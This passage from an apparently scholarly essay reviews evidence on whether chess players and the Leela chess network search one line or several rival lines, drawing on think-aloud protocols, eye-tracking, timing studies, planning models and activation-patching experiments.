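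Gobet's larger sample did show modest differences. Masters examined fewer first moves than class A players. Their lines averaged 5.0 moves, against 2.9 for class B. The average rose by about 0.6 of a move per 200 rating points, close to the half a move that Neil Charness had found in 1981 with weaker players, other positions and a ten-minute limit. But the groups did not differ reliably in the number of positions they mentioned or in the length of their longest lines. The longest line, 23 moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't judge the positions along the way and so didn't know when to stop.

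Position A may be too easy to separate the best players. A player who judges the final positions correctly can establish that White is winning by looking at most nine moves ahead. *Adaptive expert decision making* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2004) used more complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper and faster and covered more positions. For strong masters, some figures were ten times higher than in earlier studies, and the paper concludes that previous research had "vastly underestimated experts' search potential".

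But more skill doesn't always bring more search. In a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma, which Gobet summarizes, masters covered 52 positions on average in tactical problems with a ten-minute limit, while an international master and a grandmaster covered 23. Connors, Burns and Campitelli tested 22 players on two positions in *Expertise in complex decision making*. Their results largely supported de Groot's overall conclusions, although the grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and everyone searched much faster than the players in earlier studies.

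These numbers bear on a dispute about what makes an expert. Researchers who follow Simon and William Chase hold that experts recognize thousands of familiar patterns, which lets them find good moves without much search. Holding gave more weight to looking ahead. Gobet argues that recognition should both increase and reduce search, because familiar patterns supply moves, which make long lines easier to follow, and judgments, which let a player stop sooner. That would explain why the amount of search rises with skill in some positions and falls in others, but it also makes the theory hard to refute just by counting the positions players search. Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) still describe the literature as crediting experts with better pattern recognition, deeper search or both.

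The evidence on candidate moves is more consistent. In the Polish study, a player's rating correlated at 0.60 with the number of starts and at 0.61 with the total number of moves mentioned, but at −0.13 with the number of different first moves. With 16 players, that last correlation is indistinguishable from zero. In the Swiss study, the masters examined the fewest first moves of any group. So when stronger players do search more, they seem to spend the extra work on a few candidates rather than add new ones.

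### Kotov's advice

The Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov taught a much tidier method. In *Think Like a Grandmaster*, which appeared in English in 1971, he tells players to list all their candidate moves before calculating any of them, and then to go down each branch exactly once.

Few of de Groot's players worked like this. In 40 of the 46 transcripts the player started again at least once on the move they were already examining, and in 29 the player left a move for another and later came back to it. The players also did not complete a list of candidates at the outset. They often found a new candidate by seeing why an old one failed. The American grandmaster Reuben Fine discovered the winning capture in position A after six minutes, while calculating a different first move.

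One of the women's champions came closer to Kotov's rule. In 28 minutes with position A, she examined nine first moves and never returned to any of them. De Groot treated this as a weakness, because nothing she learned from the later moves led her to reconsider the earlier ones.

The Swiss results partly support Kotov, though. Masters averaged 1.1 returns to a move they had left, against 3.7 for class A players, but they restarted more often on the move they were already examining (4.9 times against 2.4). Strong players apparently tend to stay with a move until they have settled it, which is half of Kotov's advice. They still visit some branches more than once, as does the tree search in Leela's engine, which returns repeatedly to promising first moves.

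### What players leave unsaid

Every count so far covers only the moves that players mentioned. De Groot gave four reasons why a transcript might omit something: some steps never reach awareness, some go by too fast for speech, some thoughts are hard to put into words, and players hold some things back on purpose, for example when they notice a mistake before saying it aloud. The grandmaster Savielly Tartakower, who was also a journalist, spent the first part of one session making elegant but noncommittal remarks.

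The number of different first moves in a transcript is therefore best read as the minimum number the player considered. In position A, there were about 51 legal moves that the average player never examined aloud. Most probably never came to mind, but a player could have considered and rejected a few in a fraction of a second without mentioning them. In a separate experiment, de Groot showed Euwe a position for five seconds. Euwe recalled most of it and noticed a rook capture that deserved consideration. Any selection that produced this candidate happened before he spoke.

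Speaking aloud may also change how players think. Most players told de Groot that it slowed them down markedly, partly because they had to name pieces and squares where they would normally think "he takes, then I take". Having to report their thoughts may have made them more systematic than usual. Players differed a good deal in how speaking affected them. Euwe felt that his transcripts fairly represented his thinking in real games, while Salo Flohr, another grandmaster, found the task very hard and kept falling silent. A researcher comparing players like these could mistake a difference in talkativeness for a difference in search.

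K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the standard defense of the method. They argued that saying aloud what is already on their mind may slow people down a little but should not change the course of their thought, although explaining or justifying their thoughts can. Przewoźnik and Biela relied on this argument and trained their players to talk until it no longer bothered them. They also avoided asking players which options they were checking, because the question suggests that they should be checking some.

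That precaution matters for counting candidates, because a player who feels obliged to produce alternatives may invent them for the experimenter. De Groot's milder question, what the player was thinking, is less likely to cause this. But even if Ericsson and Simon are entirely right, their defense applies only to thoughts that players say aloud. Players may also reject moves without mentioning them, which is one reason psychologists have also measured eye movements and thinking times.

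## Counting candidate moves from eyes, time and choices

Psychologists can record where chess players look, how long they pause and which moves they choose without asking them to talk. To estimate the number of candidate moves from these records, they have to assume how the records relate to the lines the player considers. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

### Where players look

Two Soviet psychologists, Oleg Tikhomirov and E. D. Poznyanskaya, published early recordings of a chess player's eye movements in 1966. Three years later, Herbert Simon and Michael Barenfeld described a program, PERCEIVER, that scanned the board much as the player did in the first few seconds. It moved from piece to piece by following attacks and defenses, without building a tree of future moves. So a player whose eyes go from a bishop to the knight it attacks may be considering the capture or just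 taking in the position. Counting every square a player looks at would therefore give far too many candidates.

Comparing two nearly identical positions avoids some of this ambiguity. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes experiments with such a pair. The *Einstellung effect* occurs when the first idea that comes to mind in a familiar situation keeps a person from finding a better one. In one version of the position, the player can force checkmate in two ways. The first is a smothered mate, in which a knight attacks a king hemmed in by its own pieces. All good players know this pattern, which takes five moves here. The other checkmate is less familiar but takes only three. In the second version, one piece stands on a different square, so only the shorter checkmate works.

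The players had to find the shortest win while thinking aloud. All the strong players who saw the version with two solutions quickly noticed the smothered mate, then said they were looking for something shorter. The weaker players saw only the version with one solution. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić and colleagues, 2008) first reported this experiment.

| Group | Strength, in standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win when both worked | Found it when only the short win worked |
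|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

With the smothered mate available, international masters did about as well as class A players did without it. The familiar solution lowered strong players' performance by roughly three standard deviations, or 600 rating points.

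The eye-movement experiment, first published as *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), tested two new groups of candidate masters. Players given the position with both solutions again said they were searching for a shorter win, and again none found it. They looked mostly at the squares and pieces of the smothered mate throughout, and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter win. Everyone in the other group found the shorter win. Those players at first looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares, then turned to the key squares shortly before announcing the answer.

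Players' spoken reports can therefore overstate their search as well as understate it. Someone coding the first group's transcripts could easily conclude that these players were looking for alternatives, when they were mostly going over the line they already had. Bilalić and colleagues think the familiar pattern directs a player's attention to whatever fits it, without the player noticing. The players weren't lying, and they hadn't simply settled for a good enough move, since their instructions were to keep looking.

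The two versions also come close to the kind of test the cross-effect table describes, because moving one piece spoils one line and leaves the other intact. When the smothered mate was spoiled, players found the shorter win. They can't have simply fallen back on a safe-looking move, because they had to find the checkmate itself. The result is consistent with players working out a second line properly only after the first has failed. The first line also had a lasting effect, since players who had already struggled with the two-solution version took 78 seconds to solve the other one, while equally strong players who had never seen the two-solution version took 37 seconds.

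Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when the familiar move is a blunder. They tracked 17 experts and 17 novices, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. All the experts and most of the novices avoided the blunder, and both groups gradually stopped looking at the squares connected with it. So players can drop a first idea that turns out to be bad, but they seem to have trouble examining a second idea when the first one works.

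Gaze records can show that a player neglected a line if that line uses squares that the other lines don't. They are less useful for showing that a player compared two lines, because someone whose eyes move back and forth between two attacks might be comparing them or checking each one separately.

### Thinking time

If players need time to examine branches, they should play worse when they have less of it. In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared moves from speed chess with moves from normal games, and in 1996 Gobet and Simon analyzed matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. Both teams considered the loss of quality small and concluded that strong players depend mainly on recognizing patterns. But the ratings that two grandmasters gave the moves in Calderwood's study did not separate masters from class B players even in normal games,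 and Gobet and Simon did not report how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet later added four matches and reported a median performance of 2682 rating points, with an interquartile range of about 204, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003).

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst had made these criticisms earlier that year and presented better data. They used a chess program to find blunders by the same top grandmasters under three conditions. They usually counted a move as a blunder if the program rated it at least one and a half pawns worse than its own choice.

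| Condition | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical games | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid games | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold games | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst considered the difference between classical and rapid games substantial and took it as evidence that looking ahead is important. Gobet disagreed, arguing that if search were decisive, blunders should have risen by more than 36.5% when players had less than a sixth of the time. He added that a few players might account for most of the blunders, and that top games are often decided by errors too small to meet the program's threshold.

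Gobet's argument depends on the shape of the search, however. Suppose the number of positions a player examines is proportional to the time available. To look d moves ahead while considering b moves at every point, the player has to examine about b^d positions. With a sixth of the time, the player loses

log 6 / log b

moves of depth. If b is 30, roughly the number of legal moves, that is only half a move. If b is 3, it is 1.6 moves. A player who follows a single line would lose five-sixths of its length, unless the line was short enough to finish anyway. So a small loss of quality is what very broad search would predict, and also what good pattern recognition would predict. Speed chess can't tell them apart without some independent measure of depth.

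Players can also choose when to think longer. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million online games. For each position, they used the chess engine Stockfish to find the best move by searching one move ahead, then fifteen moves ahead. They measured the value of further thought by how much the deeper search improved the choice of move. Players took longer in positions where this value was higher, and stronger players matched their time to it more closely.

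Players must have some cue that a position deserves more thought before they have finished thinking about it. The cue could be two candidate moves that look equally good, or one promising line that leads to an unclear position. In either case, players might spend the extra time on a new branch or on more moves along the old one. Long thinking also isn't a sign of a good decision. Silicon Canals describes an analysis of chess games in which players made better moves when they had more time overall, but did worse on the moves they thought about longest, presumably because those were the hard ones.

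### Listing moves on request

A more direct method is to ask players to list their candidate moves. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), 34 players each saw four positions, two calling for tactics and two for a long-term plan. They had 15 seconds to write down the best move they could see, then 45 seconds to list their candidate moves, defined in the instructions as moves they considered before calculating in detail. They then had four minutes to calculate, after which they could keep or change their first choice. Two grandmasters, helped by Stockfish, rated the moves from 1 (a losing blunder) to 5 (the best move).

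Players listed 3.11 candidates on average. That is fewer than de Groot's transcripts contain, which is unsurprising with only 45 seconds to write.

| Group | Rating | Candidates listed | Average quality of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (10 players) | 2400 and above | 3.58 | 3.75 |
| Experts (14) | 2000 to 2399 | 3.04 | 3.26 |
| Advanced players (10) | below 2000 | 2.75 | 2.60 |

Masters listed the most moves, though the differences between groups were small enough to be chance. The researchers had expected masters to list the fewest, based on *take-the-first*, a theory Johnson and Raab developed with athletes in 2003. According to the theory, experienced people produce options roughly in order of quality, stop after three or four, and usually choose the first. Gary Klein and colleagues had reported in 1995 that skilled chess players also think of their strongest moves first. The new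 results supported this for masters, whose first listed move was better than their second and third. In the other groups, move quality did not reliably differ with the order of listing. More time helped the weaker groups, while the masters' quick choices were about as good as their final ones.

The list doesn't show whether players compared the moves on it. They were told to list moves that came to mind before any real calculation, so they probably hadn't compared them at that stage. They had also already committed to a quick choice, and some may have added moves just to fill in the form. Any serious comparison would have taken place in the last four minutes, but a player could also improve on the quick choice in that time just by following it further, seeing it fail and switching to another move. The masters' results are equally ambiguous, because a player who compares three moves will often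 play the same one as a player who never looks beyond the first.

The variety of moves across the group doesn't show how many moves each player considered, either. Together, the 34 players made about eight different quick choices per position, but each player may have thought of only one.

A better test would change what the second move on a player's list leads to, as in the cross-effect table, but the experiment did not do this.

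### Keeping part of the mind busy

Psychologists can also give players a second task that occupies one kind of memory and see whether their chess suffers. In 1996 the neuroscientist Trevor Robbins and colleagues had players solve tactical positions while doing one of three tasks: repeating a word, which blocks silent speech; tapping keys in a fixed pattern, which loads spatial memory; or producing random letters, which demands general attention. Repeating a word made no difference, tapping keys led to worse moves, and producing random letters did the most damage. The effects were about the same across players of widely varying strength. Pertti Saariluoma had similarly found in 1992 that spatial tasks, but not speaking, interfered with how players took in information from the board.

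These results suggest that players follow lines by picturing the board rather than by talking to themselves. That fits the complaint by de Groot's players that naming pieces and squares slowed them down. The results are much less informative about the number of branches, because a second task would disrupt spatial memory whether it held two rival positions for comparison or just the current position in a single line. A sharper version of the experiment might compare positions that require one long line with positions that require several short ones, keeping the total number of moves equal. If players have to hold rival results in memory, the second task should do more harm in the positions with several lines.

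### Working backward from the choices

Researchers can also model the whole search, fit the model to a player's moves and see what kind of search fits best. This is hard in chess, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions.

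The model judges a position s by counting patterns:

V(s) = Σ w_i · (own patterns of type i) − Σ w_i · (opponent's patterns of type i).

The five types are pieces near the center, two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces, three in a row and four in a row. Each has a weight w_i that the researchers estimate for each player. Another factor adjusts for whose turn it is, because three in a row is worth much more to the side about to move.

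The model then builds a tree in repeated steps:

1. Follow the best line found so far, the current principal variation, to its end.
2. Add every legal move from that position and score the results with V.
3. Discard any move that scores worse than the best one by more than a threshold θ.
4. Pass the scores back to the start, assuming that each side picks its best move.
5. Stop with probability γ, or else go back to step 1.

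Suppose the model starts with two candidate moves, which score 2.3 and 1.8. It looks further into the first and finds three replies, which lead to scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. The opponent will choose the reply that leads to 0.3, so the first move is now worth 0.3 and the model turns to the second. If the second move's score also falls on a closer look, the model may return to the first. It jumps between branches much as de Groot's players did, and it clearly searches over alternatives, because the value of one move determines how much the model explores the other.

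To imitate human mistakes, the model ignores each pattern on the board with some probability before it starts, adds random noise to its scores, and occasionally plays a random move. It has ten adjustable numbers per player in total.

In games between 40 people, the fitted model predicted 40.8% of the moves not used to fit it. It did less well when people chose between two moves in deliberately difficult positions, matching their choice 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Thirty observers who watched short sequences of play told the model from humans only 55.4% of the time.

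The model also predicted how long people took and where they looked. The team added a rule that ends the search once the preferred move has stayed the same for 50 steps. The search then ends early when one move is obvious and continues when the preferred move keeps changing among several plausible ones. The number of steps correlated at 0.35 with the time people took. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the model visited correlated at 0.54 with the squares where people looked. This is more informative than a gaze record from chess because the analysis covered only empty squares, where a player can only place a piece. The eye movements matched moves in the model's search up to seven moves ahead, most strongly for the nearest ones.

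Van Opheusden and colleagues define *planning depth* as the length of the model's principal variation, averaged over a fixed set of positions. For most people it was four to six moves. It rose by about a quarter of a move per session among 30 people who practiced for five sessions, and it also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a phone version. When players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, their estimated depth was about 0.6 of a move greater, but they didn't play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

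The absolute depth estimates are probably too high. Players reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies had found smaller figures. The basic model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its decision is settled. The more sensible stopping rule lowers the estimated depth, but the moves alone can't determine how strict that rule should be.

### Depth or breadth?

In the model, planning depth largely measures the total amount of search, which makes it hard to separate how far a player looks along each line from how many lines the player considers. The estimate depends mainly on γ, the probability of stopping (the rank correlation is −0.87), and only slightly on θ, which controls how many branches survive (−0.21). A player who began to examine four candidates instead of two, without following any of them further, might well appear to plan more deeply.

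The team also fitted models with differently shaped trees. An earlier version of the paper, *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning* (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021), gives each model's average log-likelihood per move. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the move the person played, averaged over all moves, so values closer to zero are better.

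| Model | Log-likelihood per move |
|---|---|
| Main model | −1.95 |
| Searches every branch to the same depth | −1.94 |
| Keeps the same number of branches at every position | −1.94 |
| Takes the same number of search steps every time | −1.95 |
| Never discards weak branches | −2.00 |
| Never overlooks patterns | −2.00 |
| Looks only one move ahead | −1.98 |

The first four models fit people's moves almost equally well, although their search trees have quite different shapes. In all four, stronger players search more. The moves therefore support that conclusion, but they don't show how players divide their search between depth and breadth.

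The evidence for looking ahead is also modest when averaged over ordinary positions. The model with a tree gives the observed move a typical probability of 14.2% (a log-likelihood of −1.95), compared with 13.8% (−1.98) for the model without one. The gap is still meaningful with enough data, since over 100 moves it makes the observed choices about 20 times more likely under the model with a tree. Discarding weak branches improves the fit more. That may be because people concentrate on a few candidates, but discarding branches also lets the model miss good moves, which people do for many reasons.

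A more serious gap for the question of one line or several is that the comparison includes no model that follows a single line and falls back on a rule of thumb when that line fails. Even the model that looks only one move ahead scores every legal move and picks the best. The comparison therefore shows that some form of tree search describes people well, but not that it describes them better than single-line lookahead would.

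A model's success at predicting moves doesn't show how widely people search either. Russek and colleagues note that Stockfish predicts 35 to 40% of people's chess moves, close to what the four-in-a-row model achieves in its own game. Stockfish examines vastly more branches than any person, so two searches of very different breadth can often produce the same move.

Positions where the models predict different moves would be more informative. Van Opheusden and colleagues looked for such positions to show what tree search adds. In one, the move that looks best at first loses, while the model with tree search finds a draw that depends on a forced sequence of ten moves. Researchers could use the same method to compare a narrow, deep search with a broad, shallow one. The narrow search should miss strong moves that look weak at first, and the shallow one should choose moves whose refutation lies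 far ahead.

Even then, a player who missed a move may have considered it and given up too early, or may never have noticed it. Eye movements can help distinguish these cases. Van Opheusden and colleagues examined five positions in which someone failed to complete four in a row or to block the opponent from doing so. In four of the five, the player had never looked at the crucial square.

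## Interventions on one line and on two rival lines in a chess network

An experimenter can come close to erasing one line from a chess network's computation by replacing the activations at one square partway through a run, then see what happens to the other lines. Psychologists can't do this with a human player. Jenner and colleagues used this method on the chess network Leela in puzzles that have one best line. Cruz extended it to puzzles in which Leela gives two first moves similar probabilities, and concluded that the network considers several lines.

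### Puzzles with one line to look for

Jenner's team started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each puzzle has only one move that keeps the player's advantage, and the database gives the principal variation. According to Jenner's blog post, the first results were noisy, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of the puzzles. The results became much clearer once the team discarded every puzzle that a far weaker network, Little Demon 2, could also solve. Little Demon 2 has 390,000 parameters, less than half a percent as many as Leela.

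The set kept only puzzles that were hard for the weak network, meaning that it gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one obvious reply and therefore one third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the total.

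These filters make a single line easy to study, but they remove most of the branching. Unlike Réti's position, the selected puzzles offer neither side a real choice, because Leela already clearly favors one move and the opponent's reply is obvious.

The filters also favor sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. The figure was 47% in the original set. In one example, White's knight goes to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate from h4. Most of the effects described below are stronger in puzzles of this kind, and Jenner had the impression that the same mechanisms are much rarer in random positions.

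### Finding a small change that matters

For each puzzle, the team needed an altered position to take activations from. A program chose it as follows:

1. Make every position that differs from the puzzle by one added pawn, one removed pawn, or one other piece moved to an empty square. A typical puzzle gives a few hundred.
2. Keep the positions in which Leela gives the original best move less than 10%.
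3. Drop those in which the weak network's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. At this limit, a move at 5% falls to about 4%.
4. Drop those that clearly improve the player's prospects, often because some other move has become extremely good.
5. Of the rest, take the position that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

If a network compares moves, making one move much better should lower the logits of the others, but the fourth step also discards many of the positions where this drop could appear.

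### The third move's landing square

In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's landing square, h4, and the black king. In the early layers, Leela's choice depends most on the activations at h6, as expected, since the two positions differ only there. In the middle layers it depends most on those at h4, although h4 is the same in both positions. In the late layers it depends most on those at g6, where the knight is about to land.

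The averages over all the puzzles show the same progression. Replacing the activations at the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect in each puzzle at any of the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55. Sandmann and colleagues later found a similar pattern in 8,648 puzzles that Leela solves in a middle layer but then gets wrong.

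These results are hard to explain if Leela uses only simple rules about the present position, but they don't show whether it follows one line or several. In the cross-effect table, they correspond to the effect of A's outcome on A's own logit, and that effect is −3 for all four networks.

### How the information travels

The team also patched the attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which the paper calls "backward in time". In 29.8% of the puzzles, the weight linking these two squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights.

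Setting that single weight to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing those other weights had the larger effect, so this function of L12H12 seems closely tied to sacrifices and captures.

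Other heads appear to compute what moves a piece could make after it arrives. Jenner and colleagues call them *piece-movement heads* because each one links squares that a particular kind of piece can move between. By inspecting examples, they found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of the network's 360 heads.

To test what these heads do, the team used puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. When a rook made the third move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where it landed, except back to the square it came from. Leela could then still represent the rook's move but had less access to its consequences. The log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Applying the same block to the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

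Nothing about this mechanism limits it to one line. A rook head calculates attention weights for all 64 squares at once, so in principle it could process a rook's arrival on h4 in one line and on d8 in another during the same step. The experiment shows only that Leela uses the mechanism for its top-ranked line.

The team repeated the interventions, measuring their effect on Leela's predicted probability of winning instead of its choice of move, and got similar results. However, L14H3, a head in the last layer, was very important for the predicted probability but did not stand out for the choice of move. The two outputs therefore depend partly on different components, which is another reason for caution about Jenner's informal trial with two winning moves.

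### Reading the third move

The probe that predicted the third move works much like an attention head, by scoring pairs of squares. Let h_f be the activations at the first move's landing square and h_y those at some other square y. The probability it gives to y as the third move's landing square is proportional to

exp[(U h_y) · (V h_f)],

where training sets the numbers in the matrices U and V. The 92% accuracy mentioned earlier was the peak, reached after layer 12.

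Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be only suggestive evidence. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes to the activations. The team also had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a particular different move.

The probe could also test for rival lines. It takes the first move's landing square as an input, so an experimenter could enter the landing square of Leela's second choice and check whether the probe predicts the correct follow-up to that move. Success would show that the activations contain a second line, but not that Leela uses it. Jenner and colleagues tested the probe only on the correct line.

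The paper lists this restriction to one line among its main limitations. In the blog post, Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines, based on anecdotal evidence that was hard to turn into a systematic experiment.

### The missing reply

A line includes the opponent's moves, but patching the landing square of the second move, which is the opponent's, had little effect. This is hard to test in 83% of the puzzles, because the first two moves land on the same square. But patching the second move's square had no notable effect in the other 17% either.

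Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The reply may be so obvious that Leela needs little information about it. Or erasing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse. The second explanation makes sense if Leela looks ahead, since a move that works against the best reply should also work against a weaker one.

Cruz's probes decoded the opponent's moves with high accuracy, generally best at layer 13, so the network contains information about the reply even though patching those squares showed no strong direct effect. In five-move lines, however, the probes decoded the opponent's second reply (the fourth move) less accurately than the player's next move (the fifth). That is odd if Leela works out the fourth move before the fifth. It would make more sense if Leela recognized a sequence of its own moves and roughly checked whether the opponent could interfere.

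Jenner also noticed a head that seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but never studied it in detail. So there is no direct evidence on whether Leela compares the opponent's possible replies, as Shannon's program does when it takes the minimum.

### Up to the seventh move

Before studying rival lines, Cruz asked how far ahead Leela looks along a single line. Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the moves land, numbering each new square in order. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent captures on the square where the player's first move landed, and the player's next move lands on a different square.

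| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved | Largest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Medium | None |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that just replied | Smallest | None |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Not separable from the first move | L11H10 and L11H13 |

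Similar effects appear later in the line. Patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the last three moves repeat the 112 pattern. The effect is moderate in 11234 and almost absent in 11233. L12H12 is again involved and sometimes carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first. Cruz takes this as evidence that the mechanism is fairly general and not tied to a particular turn. But some patterns don't fit. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the head carries information from the third move, where Cruz's rule would predict the fifth.

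Cruz tested the seventh move, the player's fourth turn, on a separate set of 2,200 puzzles with looser filters. Patching the move's landing square had a small effect in most groups. In the group where every move after the first two lands on a new square, a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's lookahead.

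These results concern depth, and a network that follows only one line could produce all of them. They also show that the type of position matters greatly. For example, L12H12 is most active when checkmate is near, while another head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines without a checkmate. Averaging over mixed puzzles can hide such differences.

### Two first moves with similar probabilities

To look for rival lines, Cruz needed positions in which Leela rates two first moves, A and B, about equally and each has one clear continuation. Moves A and B land on squares 1A and 1B, and the player's next moves land on 3A and 3B.

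| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| The principal variation has three moves and no checkmate | Leela treats positions near checkmate differently |
| Leela gives A and B at least 30% each | Neither is a clear favorite |
| In each line, Leela gives the reply and the next move at least 70% each | Each first move leads to one clear line |
| One of the two lines is the principal variation | Leela is close to solving the puzzle |
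| 1A, 1B, 3A and 3B are four different squares, and the replies don't land on 3A or 3B | The experimenter can tell the effects apart |
| The weak network misses the correct first move but expects the reply | The puzzle is hard but has an obvious reply |
| One small change to the position makes both A and B bad | The change treats the two lines alike |

Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 (about one in 6,700) met these requirements. Cruz sorted them by landing squares and reports patching results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, a total of 267, or fewer than half of the 609.

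In the group of 71, the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both lines, so the opponent may be answering A and B with the same move. If so, the two lines share part of their continuation.

Patching 1B consistently raised the log odds of A, and patching 3B often did too. Patching 1A and 3A had the corresponding effects on B. The effects of patching 1B and 3B seemed largest in the groups where L12H12 was most active. Cruz interprets the 1A and 1B results as Leela weighing immediate alternatives, and the 3A and 3B results as Leela considering their longer-term consequences.

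All of these effects were smaller than in the one-line puzzles, which Cruz attributes largely to the split in Leela's probabilities. With the probability split, each move starts lower and has less far to fall in the altered position. A move that falls from 90% to 10% loses 4.4 in log odds, while one that falls from 45% to 10% loses only 2.0. Lowering a move's logit by 1 still lowers its log odds by 1 whatever its starting probability, so the split doesn't shrink the effects by itself.

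### How much the probabilities explain

Normalization alone could produce the effect of 1B on A. The replacement activations come from a position in which B is a bad move, so inserting them at 1B in a late layer should lower B's logit. That would raise the log odds of A even in a network without lookahead.

We can calculate how large the rise should be. Let s be B's share of all the probability that doesn't belong to A. If patching lowers B's logit by d and changes nothing else, the log odds of A rise by

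−ln(1 − s(1 − e^(−d))).

Suppose A and B have probabilities of 45% each and the remaining moves share 10%. Then s is about 0.82, and a drop of 1 in B's logit raises the log odds of A by 0.73. A's probability rises from 45% to 63% although its own logit hasn't changed. If A and B start at 30% each, the lowest values Cruz allowed, the log odds of A rise by 0.32.

The same explanation could cover the effect of 3B on A. But the landing square of B's follow-up doesn't normally feed into B's logit directly, so if patching it lowers that logit, Leela must have used information about the follow-up to score B. The result is therefore evidence that Leela computes something about the line after B in at least some positions, but not that the outcome of this line affects the score of A.

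There is another possible explanation. The piece that would move to 3B next turn can sometimes go there immediately, as the rook might go to h4 in the earlier example. The logit of that immediate move depends directly on the patched square. If patching lowers that logit, both A and B gain some probability, and the rise in A has nothing to do with the line after B. This explanation is easy to check, and it can't account for much of the effect where such moves had little probability to begin with.

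Cruz also reports that spoiling one line often leads Leela to choose the other. The two moves are so close in probability that a small drop in one is enough to reverse their order. A network can also switch to B without having computed where B leads, as the one-line network in the cross-effect table does.

### One line in each position?

The effect of 3B is evidence against one simple version of single-line lookahead, in which Leela always follows the line that starts with its most likely first move. In Cruz's labeling, A is that move and B is the second choice. If Leela followed only A, the follow-up to B should not matter.

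But the published results are averages over groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, so Leela could also have produced them by following A in some puzzles and B in others. The shaded bands on Cruz's graphs of these results don't show whether this happened, because they indicate the uncertainty of the average, not how much individual puzzles differ.

This possibility is worth taking seriously because, even in the one-line puzzles, Jenner found large effects in some positions and none in others. Cruz also notes that in about half to two-thirds of the two-line puzzles, the probabilities of the two first moves still differed noticeably, so Leela may have treated those positions as having one main line.

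The results also may not apply to puzzles in which Leela gives one move a much higher probability than the others. A network that finds a clear win usually gives it a high probability, so requiring two moves with nearly equal probability selects positions where lookahead has not settled the choice. In such positions, Leela might follow more lines than usual or rely more on rules of thumb.

### Separate links for separate lines

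Cruz also removed individual attention weights from L12H12 in the two-line puzzles. The weights that mattered linked 3A to 1A and 3B to 1B. Removing links between the lines, such as from 3B to 1A, had no significant effect. Cruz concludes that the head processes each branch independently.

This supports hypothesis 2, in which the network works out lines separately. Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by replacing Leela's components with simpler approximations that are easier to interpret. They report "parallel reasoning behavior" that fits the design of the move output.

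The head treats the two lines independently, but this is limited evidence about whether Leela compares them. L12H12 is only one of 360 heads, and Cruz excluded checkmates, where the head is most active. Leela could also compare the lines elsewhere, such as through *smolgen*, an unusual component that adjusts the attention weights using information from the whole board. Through smolgen, the line after B could change how strongly 1A draws on 3A without any direct link between the two lines. Averaging is a problem here too, because if Leela followed A in some puzzles and B in others, the average would again show two separate links.

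The head also carries information along lines that Leela doesn't play. In some puzzles Leela preferred a wrong move, yet L12H12 still mainly linked the squares of the correct line. Leela had evidently represented part of a line that it didn't choose. This fits a network that considers several lines, but it also fits one that follows a single line and then rejects it for a safer move.

### Two checkmates at once

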